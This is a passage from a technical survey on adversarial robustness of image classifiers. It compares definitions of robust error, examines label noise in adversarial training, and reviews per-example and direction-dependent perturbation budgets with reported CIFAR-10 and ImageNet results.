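False labels inside a perturbation ball affect both evaluation and training. Researchers have proposed other ways to count errors and looked for the harm that false labels cause in training. A two-class problem with one numeric input is enough to show both effects exactly.

### Three ways to count an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted definitions of a successful attack by what they compare with the model's prediction on the altered input. Some compare it with the model's prediction on the original input, which measures only stability. Others compare it with the original input's true label, which gives the standard robust error, or with the altered input's true label, which gives what might be called the true-label robust error.

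Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, kept the original label but ignored any change that alters the true class, which gives a label-preserving robust error. With f for the classifier and O for the oracle, a change δ counts as a successful attack on x under these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard:}\quad & f(x+\delta)\neq O(x)\\
\text{true-label:}\quad & f(x+\delta)\neq O(x+\delta)\\
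\text{label-preserving:}\quad & f(x+\delta)\neq O(x)\ \text{ and }\ O(x+\delta)=O(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Each error is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the budget meets the condition.

Some papers call the standard (constant-in-the-ball) error the "corrupted-instance" risk and the true-label (exact-in-the-ball) error the "error-region" risk, as *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) explains.

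If the label-preservation assumption holds for every input, all three errors are equal. If it fails, the label-preserving error can't exceed either of the others, but the standard error may be higher or lower than the true-label error, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points out. In the two-pixel example, the standard error was lower for the classifier with the misplaced boundary.

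### A threshold on a line

Suppose each input is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The true class is positive above zero and negative below it, and the budget is 0.2.

The perfect classifier has its threshold at zero. An attacker can push any input between −0.2 and 0.2 across that threshold. Those inputs cover a length of 0.4 on a line of length 2, so the standard robust error is 20%. But the true class changes at the same point as the classifier's answer, so the other two errors are zero.

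Another classifier has its threshold at 0.1, so it wrongly calls everything between 0 and 0.1 negative. Its three errors are:

- **Standard.** An attacker can make the classifier say "negative" for positive inputs up to 0.3, and "positive" for negative inputs above −0.1. Together these cover 0.4 of the line, or 20%.
- **True-label.** An attacker can reach the misclassified stretch from anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3, which is 25% of the inputs.
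- **Label-preserving.** Positive inputs up to 0.3 can reach that stretch without changing class. Negative inputs can't, so the error is 15%.

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Standard robust error | True-label robust error | Label-preserving robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The standard robust error is the same for every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2, because moving the threshold to the right exposes more positive inputs to attack but protects an equal number of negative ones. A benchmark that reported only standard robust error would give a classifier with 10% ordinary error the same rank as a perfect one.

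The result also depends on the exact definition. Suggala and colleagues exclude inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which they count as ordinary errors, so their measure gives 10% instead of 15% for the threshold at 0.1.

With a larger budget, the standard measure can favour a useless classifier. The perfect classifier's standard robust error equals the budget, reaching 100% when the budget is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs at any budget, so its error is lower than the perfect classifier's whenever the budget is above 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* generalises this to any case where the ball covers the whole input space. A constant function then minimises the standard error, while the true function minimises the true-label error.

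Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the problem appears at the smallest possible budget, one bit. Each input is a string of bits, and its class depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any one of those positions changes the true class, so even the correct function has a standard robust error of 100%.

### Problems with the alternatives

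Both alternatives need the true label at any point an attacker might choose, which for images means asking people.

The true-label robust error also magnifies small mistakes. In the example above, a classifier with its threshold at 0.001 has an ordinary error of 0.05%, but its true-label robust error is 20.05%, because an attacker can push about a fifth of all inputs into the misclassified stretch. The label-preserving error is 10.05%. Both the true-label and label-preserving errors fall to zero only when the threshold is exactly right.

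Diochnos and colleagues proved that this magnification is unavoidable when inputs are random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise its true-label error to 50%, and one who may flip about 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. For 10,000-bit inputs, those limits are about 117 and 234 flips. The result holds for every classifier and every true function, though the researchers note that it doesn't cover image distributions.

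Data also limits what a model can learn about the true class. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a dataset in which the first two bits of every input are equal and the true class is either the first bit or the second. Both rules label every example correctly, so a model can't learn which is true from any number of examples. Flipping one of these bits makes the rules disagree, and any answer the model gives for the changed input is wrong under one of them. The model's true-label robust error is therefore at least 50% under at least one of the two rules. The standard measure fills in the missing information by copying the original label.

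### Attacks that move parallel to the true boundary

Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact formulas for the error of linear classifiers under "consistent" attacks, which leave the true classifier's score unchanged. This condition is stricter than preserving the label, since the attacker can move an input only parallel to the true boundary. On a line there is no parallel direction, so only the ordinary errors remain, and the classifier with its threshold at 0.1 has a consistent robust error of 5%.

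In more dimensions, the result depends on the angle θ between the model's weights and the true weights. Under an L2 budget, if the true labels contain no noise,

$$E_{\text{consistent}}(\varepsilon)=E_{\text{standard}}(\varepsilon\sin\theta)$$

If the angle is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so a consistent attack does as much damage as an unrestricted attack with half the budget. For normally distributed inputs, they also show that the consistent error is at least sin θ times the standard error, which is at least half the standard error at this angle. If the model is perfectly aligned with the truth, the consistent error is zero, but the standard error is still positive because the attacker can push inputs across the true boundary.

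Their main result describes models trained on data, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. More data reduced both errors, and the consistent error fell faster. Over the range they plotted, giving a model more features than it needs reduced the consistent robust error but slightly increased the standard one. A version of the consistent error that leaves out inputs the model already got wrong also rose slightly. With an extremely large number of features, the trends in the two consistent measures reversed. Two researchers comparing the same pair of models could therefore disagree about which is more robust because they counted errors differently.

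The consistent error is a lower bound on the label-preserving error because it excludes some perturbations that keep the label. The standard error is an upper bound.

### How training moves the boundary

In the example on the line, the standard measure gave no reason to prefer the perfect threshold, but no reason to avoid it either. That changes if one class is more common near the boundary. Suppose three quarters of the inputs are positive, still spread evenly over their half of the line. For a threshold t between −0.2 and 0.2, the standard robust error is

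$$0.75\,(0.2+t)+0.25\,(0.2-t)=0.2+0.5\,t$$

Robust error measured against each input's original label is 20% at the perfect threshold and falls to 10% at t = −0.2. This is the minimum, because moving the threshold further left only makes more negative inputs vulnerable to attack. At t = −0.2, the classifier labels every input between −0.2 and 0 as positive, which raises its ordinary error from 0% to 5% and its true-label robust error from 0% to 25%.

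This happens because the balls around positive inputs near zero include negative inputs, and training labels everything in those balls positive. The balls around nearby negative inputs are labelled negative, but there are only a third as many. Training minimises the total loss, so the model learns to predict the more common class, positive, where the balls overlap.

Suggala and colleagues proved a general version for training that minimises ordinary error plus λ times the additional error that attacks cause, where λ = 1 gives the standard robust error. If some classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error never changes its answer within the budget of any input, this training also produces a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. If no such classifier exists, any sufficiently large λ produces a classifier with a higher ordinary error than necessary. In the example, moving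 the threshold left by a small distance s adds 0.25s to the ordinary error and removes 0.75s of the additional error from attacks, so training moves the threshold whenever λ is above one third.

One experiment tested the theorem on points in two squares 2 units apart, with the true boundary 1 unit from each. The labels were deliberately noisy, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Linear classifiers trained with budgets of up to 1 reached that minimum. With larger budgets and a large λ, their error rose above it.

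Suggala and colleagues proved that no such conflict exists under the label-preserving definition, as long as the oracle is itself a best classifier. But changing the definition doesn't make ordinary models robust. They constructed a linear classifier whose ordinary error was within 2 percentage points of the minimum, yet small label-preserving attacks succeeded on at least 95% of inputs. The classifier gave tiny weights to many irrelevant features, and an attacker could change all those features at once.

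They left open whether image benchmarks meet the condition at the usual budgets. The later ratings of attacked CIFAR-10 images suggest that a few percent of test images don't meet it at 8/255.

### Label noise in adversarial training

A network that trains on wrong labels can eventually memorise them and do worse on new images. Adversarially trained networks often show a similar pattern called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines.

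*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that copied labels are a cause. It treats an image's true label as a set of probabilities rather than a single class. If an attack turns a clear cat into a picture that is 90% cat and 10% something else, copying the label "cat" is slightly wrong, even though "cat" is still the best answer. By this argument, doing so for every training image is equivalent to giving at least 10% of the images wrong labels. This definition of a false label is broader than one based on agreement among people, because most careful viewers would still call each picture a cat.

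For an attacker who knows the true class probabilities and takes a single gradient step, they proved a lower limit on the amount of noise. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\text{label noise}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average probability of the correct label on clean images, L limits how steeply the class probabilities change, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest amounts of curvature. For small budgets, the noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean image is completely unambiguous, q is 1 and the formula does not guarantee any noise. The claim that attacks on clear photographs also produce noise therefore depends on experiments.

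In one experiment, Dong and colleagues attacked a set of CIFAR-10 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network normally on the resulting fixed set. With a large budget such as 16/255, the network overfitted badly, while a network trained on images with random noise did not, even with noise as large as 80/255. Robust overfitting also disappeared at small budgets and when they used only the clearest training images, as the formula predicts. When they continued adversarial training for more than 1,000 epochs, the robust error of a large network eventually fell again, as other researchers had seen in ordinary training with many wrong labels.

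To replace the copied labels, they then adversarially trained one network, used its predictions on attacked images to make new labels, and trained a second network with those labels. For CIFAR-10, each new label gave 80% weight to the first network's prediction, slightly softened, and 20% to the copied label. If the softened prediction for an attacked image of a cat was 60% cat, the second network would train towards 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68% cat.

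| Dataset | Copied labels: best robust accuracy | Copied labels: at end of training | New labels: best robust accuracy | New labels: at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss from overfitting shrank from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25. Clean accuracy at the point of best robust accuracy also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%.

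This is good evidence that copied labels aren't the best training targets, but weaker evidence that they are false. Nobody asked people to label the attacked images. Dong and colleagues used a network's predictions in place of the true probabilities, and their proof that this substitution is accurate requires many training images to lie within small distances of one another, whereas CIFAR-10 images are mostly much farther apart than the budget. Softer labels may also help for other reasons, such as by discouraging overconfidence. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, say the cause of robust overfitting is unclear, noting that some researchers blame high-loss training examples and others blame low-loss ones.

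### Margins that are too wide

The shifted threshold in the example leaves every positive input at least 0.2 from the classifier's boundary, although some are very close to the true one. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, reported a similar effect in deep networks. Adversarial training pushed the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the examples in some directions attacks use, which reduced clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reported excessive margins and attributed part of the accuracy loss to them.

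Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reduced the effect by adding deliberately mislabeled examples to the training data, which improved clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Hameed and Buesser got the same kind of improvement by adding similar "helper" examples to methods that prevent robust overfitting.

We would expect wide margins if balls extended past the true boundary, but a network may also keep the same answer well beyond the training budget when every image inside the budget has the right label. These studies measured where the networks' boundaries moved but did not measure where people would put them.

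### Why does robust training reduce accuracy?

Researchers have given three main explanations for the lower clean accuracy of robust networks: accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, some balls cross class boundaries, or the networks fail to generalize to new images.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, using data with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can make these features look exactly like the other class by shifting each one by 0.06, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable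 feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. For this data, no classifier can have both the accuracy of the first and the robustness of the second.

This conflict is real, but the ball also crosses a class boundary, at least if the true class means the most likely class given the features. After the shift, the weak features are such strong evidence for the other class that even the best possible classifier would usually change its answer. Suggala and colleagues attributed claims of an unavoidable tradeoff to a definition that counts such changes as mistakes.

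Yang and colleagues replied that the example doesn't resemble image datasets. Its classes overlap, and the conflict appears only when the budget is at least as large as the gap between the class averages, which is 0.06 in the example. The recorded images of different classes are far enough apart that one classifier can fit all the copied labels, whether or not those labels are true.

They blamed poor generalisation instead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but only 43.51% on test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. The table also includes TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises changes in the prediction within the ball.

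| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap between training and test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00 points |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 49.94 points |
| Adversarial with dropout | 85.20% | 43.07% | 44.05 points |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 48.58% | 42.65 points |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 26.49 points |

Dropout helped more on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. With a milder setting of TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 96.66% at best. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss in clean accuracy remained even with dropout.

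Poor generalisation and false labels are compatible explanations for the drop in clean accuracy, since memorising false labels is one way to generalise badly. But a result from Yang and colleagues suggests that false labels cause only part of the drop. They trained on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 0.005, little more than one grey level. Changes that small are very unlikely to alter what a photograph shows, yet adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33%.

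The other comparison is between CIFAR-10 networks trained at the same budget. The current RobustBench leader has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, ten points higher than the adversarially trained network in the table. The balls around the test images are the same for both networks, so their contents can't have made most of the older network's loss of clean accuracy unavoidable. Larger networks and more training images recovered most of that loss, though the best ordinary networks are still more accurate, at 99.5%.

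On MNIST, the size of the budget seems to matter more. At a budget of 0.1, Yang and colleagues' larger network reached 98.03% robust accuracy and 99.48% clean accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 99.51% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Accuracy and robustness therefore barely conflict at 0.1, unlike at 0.4, where people can turn most digits into other digits.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

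In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) investigated which training images cause the loss in accuracy. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget of 8/255 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of that budget could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations for these images to a tenth of the budget, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness. Using a tenth of the budget for them also gave better clean accuracy than using the full budget. Shrinking the perturbations for the remaining images in the same way greatly reduced robustness.

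For images near the network's boundary, training on the full ball reduced accuracy and gained almost nothing. False labels would produce this result, since balls around images near a true class boundary are the most likely to cross it. But an image can also be near the network's boundary because the network represents it poorly, even if any person would easily recognize it as a cat. Wang and colleagues assume that the perturbations leave the meaning of the images unchanged, and they attribute the result to a mismatch between the images and the network's internal representation of them.

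Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how far perturbations moved a network's raw class scores. In an ordinarily trained network, random perturbations that caused mistakes moved the scores further than those that didn't. In an adversarially trained network under PGD, successful attacks moved the scores less than failed ones. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training makes networks too insensitive to perturbations, and that encouraging the scores to change smoothly would place the boundary better. A simpler explanation is that successful attacks tend to start from images near the boundary, where a small change in the scores is enough to cause a mistake. Under either explanation, training the network harder to keep its scores constant is unlikely to correct these mistakes.

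Theoretical work has added some support for the generalisation account. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, studied a simple regression problem in which every training label is correct and the attacker can make only changes that preserve the true answer. A model could still need many more examples to resist attack than to predict new inputs accurately. False labels can't explain this vulnerability, because the problem contains none. However, the result is for a linear model with idealised data, which is very different from an image network.

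Rauter and colleagues asked people to label altered digits, but none of these studies included human labels for attacked training photographs. Researchers could attack photographs at 8/255, then train one network on labels copied from the original photographs and another on labels people give the attacked versions. The difference in clean accuracy between the two networks would estimate how much of the accuracy loss comes from false labels.

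## Can the allowed perturbations be fitted to the classes?

If a fixed ball sometimes crosses a class boundary, an obvious remedy is to change its size or shape. Researchers have tried giving each example its own budget, setting limits based on the distances between training images, restricting changes more in some directions than in others, and replacing pixel distance with a measure of how similar two images look. Nobody can label every image near an example, so each method must use more easily obtained information to estimate where the class boundaries are.

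### A separate budget for each example

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) wanted to give each training image the largest budget that keeps images of other classes out of its ball. They acknowledged that they could not know this budget in advance, so they used the model's mistakes as a guide.

In each epoch, the algorithm runs PGD on each image with a budget slightly above that image's current one. If the model still gives the right label, the algorithm raises the image's budget. If not, it repeats the attack at the current budget, then keeps that budget if the model gives the right label and lowers it otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the first attack exceeded the current budget by 1.9 grey levels, but the algorithm changed the stored budget by only a tenth of that, so a budget of 8 could become 8.19 or 7.81. An untrained network fails almost every attack,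 which would shrink all the budgets at once, so training started with 5 or 10 warm-up epochs at a fixed budget of 8/255.

The average budget settled at about 11 grey levels, but budgets varied widely between images. Images with small budgets often looked ambiguous, and attacks at 16/255 visibly turned some of them into another class. Images with large budgets looked hardly any different after the same attack. The researchers judged this by eye from examples and did not report a count by independent labellers.

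On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18 network's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by almost nine points and robust accuracy fell by almost three. Smaller fixed budgets also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, so Balaji and colleagues trained comparison networks at every budget from 1 to 8 grey levels. None matched the adaptive method on both clean and robust accuracy.

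On ImageNet, they compared it with training at a fixed 16/255, four times the usual budget. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%. It was also more accurate under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, but at 16/255 its accuracy fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

### The model's boundary and the true one

A successful attack shows where the model changes its answer, which may not be where the true class changes. In the earlier example of inputs on a line, the true class changes at zero. Suppose a model's threshold is at 0.1 instead. Attacks on a positive input at 0.15 succeed once the budget exceeds 0.05, so the adaptive rule shrinks that input's budget to about 0.05, although the true boundary is 0.15 away. Attacks on a negative input at −0.05 fail until the budget reaches 0.15, so that input's budget grows to about 0.15. The ball around it then includes positive inputs, which training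 labels negative.

Both balls end at the model's own threshold, so training on the attacked examples does not tend to move it. Only a positive training example between 0 and 0.1 can correct the error, because the model misclassifies it even without an attack. Balaji and colleagues train on the clean version of such examples. The adaptive budgets' information about the true classes therefore comes from the same labelled images that ordinary training uses. These budgets may still be better than one fixed budget if the model's boundary is already close to the true one, as it plausibly is for many clear photographs.

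Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, also objected to a single budget. They called the usual choice arbitrary and noted that the standard budgets do not reliably keep changes imperceptible. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works with each example's margin, the length of the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_\delta \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y$$

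To estimate the margin, the algorithm runs PGD at a starting budget and searches along the line from the original image to the attacked one for the point where the prediction changes. It takes a training step on the image at that point, with the original label. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss there, with a suitable step size, pushes the model's boundary farther from the original image. The algorithm stops widening an image's margin once it reaches a cap, d_max, and trains normally on images the model already gets wrong.

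MMA uses the same cap, d_max, for every example, so it still requires choosing a distance. If an example's true class changes at a distance smaller than d_max, training still tries to push the model's boundary past that point. The only thing limiting this is that training also tries to widen the margins of the training images on the other side.

### Per-example budgets under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested MMA among 49 models when they introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the reported robust accuracy was 47.18% for the MMA network and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 41.44% and 44.04%, reversing their order.

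Much of the difference came from the attack's loss function. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left the MMA network with 50.12% accuracy, but the version that targets particular wrong classes reduced it to 41.74%. The two versions gave nearly the same result for the network of Mądry and colleagues. MMA did better than that network on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, scoring 91.40% to its 88.50%. A related method by Jungeum Kim and Xiao Wang, which uses a reference model in place of the best possible classifier, fell from 57.23% to 34.22% on CIFAR-10.

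Balaji and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed and relied mainly on PGD. Running PGD for 1,000 steps does not help if the loss points it in the wrong direction, so their robust accuracies may be too high for the same reason.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, set budgets with a formula instead of a search. Their first version is

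$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha m_i}$$

where m is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. With α = 0.58, their setting for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image that the model classifies correctly with near certainty gets a budget of about 14/255. An image on the model's boundary gets 8/255, and one that it confidently misclassifies gets about 4.5/255.

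Their second version replaces m with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities lie from that of the correct class. This measure is never negative, so no budget falls below 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and their α of 0.62, an image that the model assigns to a wrong class with complete certainty gets a larger budget (9.7/255) than an image for which the model gives all ten classes equal probability.

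Both versions train at 4/255 for 80 epochs before the new budgets take effect. Fakorede and colleagues compared them with MMA and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and a fixed test budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
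| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |
| Budget from the margin in probability | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| Budget from the spread of probabilities | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

MMA again looks slightly better than standard training under PGD and much worse under AutoAttack. The formula-based budgets still give gains of about two points under AutoAttack. These gains make the budgets useful for the standard benchmark but are not evidence that the budgets fit the classes. Fakorede and colleagues wanted harder training examples, and the formulas use only the original labels and the model's own probabilities. The clearest-looking images get perturbation balls almost twice as large as the standard one, and the benchmark still scores every attacked image by its original label.

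### Regions drawn from the training images

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, argued that balls around training images cover too little. They modelled each class as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A robust classifier has to be right within ε of every point on that surface, a region they call a tube, but adversarial training covers only the balls around the training images.

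Most of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer edge, where the balls cover little. If a point is a distance ε directly above a spot on the surface, and that spot is a small distance s from the nearest training image, then the point is √(ε² + s²) from the image. This is more than ε for any s above zero, so the point is outside the image's ball.

The shortfall in coverage grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose a flat two-dimensional surface has one training example for every two units of area, and each example is the center of an L2 ball of radius 1. In d dimensions, the balls cover at most about π/d of the tube of points within distance 1 of the surface, which is 26% when d is 12 and 0.6% when d is 502.

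Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier needs less training data than a model that is guaranteed correct only inside balls of radius r around its training examples. Here r is the distance from each class surface to the boundary midway between the classes. To classify every point within ε of a class surface correctly, the nearest-neighbour classifier needs a training example within 2(r − ε) of every point on the surface, while the other model needs one within r − ε. If the classes are two parallel flat sheets with k dimensions, this halved spacing means the other model needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, up to a constant factor. That is about a thousand times as many if k is 20, which is roughly the earlier estimate of the number of dimensions in which photographs of one class vary.

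They therefore replaced the ball with a Voronoi cell, which contains every point nearer to one training example than to any other:

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\|x'-z\|\ \text{for every other training example } z\}$$

The cells cover the whole space and overlap only at their edges, and nobody has to choose a budget. During training, an attack takes gradient steps from the original image and stops if the next step would leave the cell. To save time, the algorithm compares distances only with the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes. It ignores examples of the same class, since crossing into their cells does no harm.

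On artificial data with two flat sheets and ten extra dimensions, networks trained on cells had an average accuracy of 0.99 over a range of attack sizes, and networks trained on balls had 0.94. With 500 extra dimensions, the averages were 0.92 and 0.87. The ball-trained networks lost only 0.07 although their balls covered a far smaller share of the tube, so much of what networks learn inside the balls evidently generalizes to points outside them. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes nothing about the model's predictions outside the balls.

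On MNIST, the new network performed about as well as Mądry and colleagues' network up to a perturbation size of 0.3. At 0.4 it kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for theirs. On CIFAR-10 the two networks had the same average score, 0.29, but the new one was less accurate on clean images and more accurate under large perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested only with FGSM and the basic iterative method, so stronger attacks might lower these scores.

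Even if the MNIST score at 0.4 is accurate, it is a doubtful achievement, because a person can turn most digits into other digits within that budget. A network that keeps the original label on 76.3% of digits under every perturbation within the budget must misread many of those altered digits.

Unlike a fixed ball, the cells take into account the labels of nearby training images, but they are far too large to ensure that perturbed images keep their true class. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54 grey levels apart, so any point within 27 levels of a training image is at least as close to it as to any training image of another class. The region that the algorithm allows therefore includes the whole ball of radius 27/255. Some attacked photographs had already lost their original class at 8/255.

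The cells also contain real photographs of other classes. In L-infinity distance, most CIFAR-10 test images are nearest to a training image of another class, so they lie in that image's cell. An attack that moved far enough inside the cell could reach the test photograph, and training would then give that photograph the wrong label.

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) requires the attacker to stay inside both the ball and the cell, mainly to improve evaluation. For example, suppose a point of class A is at (1, 1) and a point of class B is at (2, 1). With an L2 budget of 1, each point lies in the other's ball, so no classifier can be fully robust and also label both points correctly. The cells stop each attacker halfway, at x = 1.5, which removes the conflict. The method needs no second model to judge where the classes end.

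If the budget is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the combined region is the ball, and the score equals standard robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues proved that, as the budget grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets the best possible score on the training data, and any other classifier with that score must agree with it everywhere except on the edges of the cells. They set aside how well a model does on new data. This matters because at large budgets the measure rewards agreement with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gets most new CIFAR-10 images wrong. At the standard budget, the cells separate differently labelled CIFAR-10 images no further than the balls already do, so the false labels inside the balls remain.

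### Limits that depend on direction

Whether a change alters the class depends on its direction as well as its size. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no recognizable meaning to a viewer.

Muthukumar and colleagues built a limit, called projected displacement, that takes direction into account. For an image x, they treat the direction towards any training image of another class as unsafe, because moving far enough that way certainly changes the class. The score of a change δ depends on how far it goes in its most dangerous direction:

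$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

Here x̃ ranges over selected training images of other classes, and u is the unit vector pointing from x to x̃. The dot product measures how far δ moves towards x̃. Dividing by the distance from x to x̃ turns this into a fraction of that distance, and β is the fraction that scores 1. Muthukumar and colleagues set β to 1/2, so a change that goes halfway to an image of another class scores 1.

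In the two-pixel example from the start, a cat sits at (0.40, 0.30), the only recorded dog is at (0.75, 0.30), and the true boundary is a vertical line at 0.5. The unsafe direction is (1, 0) and the dog is 0.35 away, so the denominator is half that distance, 0.175. For the change (0.05, 0.20), the dot product is 0.05 and the score is 0.05/0.175, or 0.29. The change (0.20, 0.05) is the same size in every norm, but its score is 1.14.

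| Change | New image | True class | Score, β = 1/4 | Score, β = 1/2 | Score, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.05, +0.20) | (0.45, 0.50) | Cat | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| (+0.20, +0.05) | (0.60, 0.35) | Dog | 2.29 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| (+0.15, 0) | (0.55, 0.30) | Dog | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

With a limit of 1 and β at 1/2, the rule correctly allows the first change and forbids the second, but it wrongly allows the third. The midpoint between the recorded cat and dog is at 0.575, and the class changes before that. Setting β to 1/4 gives the right answer for all three, while setting it to 1 allows them all. The best value depends on where the true boundary lies between the two images, which the training data don't show. Muthukumar and colleagues call their choice of 1/2 a heuristic.

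With β at 1/2 and a limit of 1, the allowed region is the set of points at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as to any selected image of another class. This is a Voronoi cell like those of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, drawn with L2 distance and fewer images. Lowering the limit shrinks the cell towards x without changing its shape, so even a small region can extend farther in safe directions.

The method also does not detect the unrecognisable images at the top of the two-pixel sheet. Moving the second cat, at (0.20, 0.70), straight up takes the image away from the recorded dog, so the score is zero at any distance, even after the image stops showing a cat. Muthukumar and colleagues say they did not design the score to detect images outside the normal range of the data.

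They also define an exact version that uses the true distance to the edge of the class in every unsafe direction, and prove that the true labelling is fully robust under it at a limit of 1. Computing that version would require knowing where every class ends.

### Projected displacement on ImageNet

Using all the training images would take too long, so Muthukumar and colleagues chose 50 images from each ImageNet class. Their algorithm starts from a random image and repeatedly adds the image least similar to those already chosen. With 1,000 classes, this gives each photograph 49,950 unsafe directions.

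They tested the score on 5,000 photographs with 30 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They assumed that these distortions leave the class unchanged. As unsafe changes, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes, which turns one photograph into the other when added to it. The table gives scores for one photograph of a lionfish, including scores from DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity.

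| Change to the lionfish photograph | L-infinity | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a picture of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Greater brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

L-infinity gives heavy noise nearly the same score as replacing the image with a different picture, whereas projected displacement gives the noise less than a sixth of the replacement's score. Across the whole test, a suitable limit on either projected displacement or DreamSim excluded the replacements and allowed most of the distortions. But a limit of 1 on projected displacement would still exclude a brightened picture of the lionfish, even though brightening doesn't change its class.

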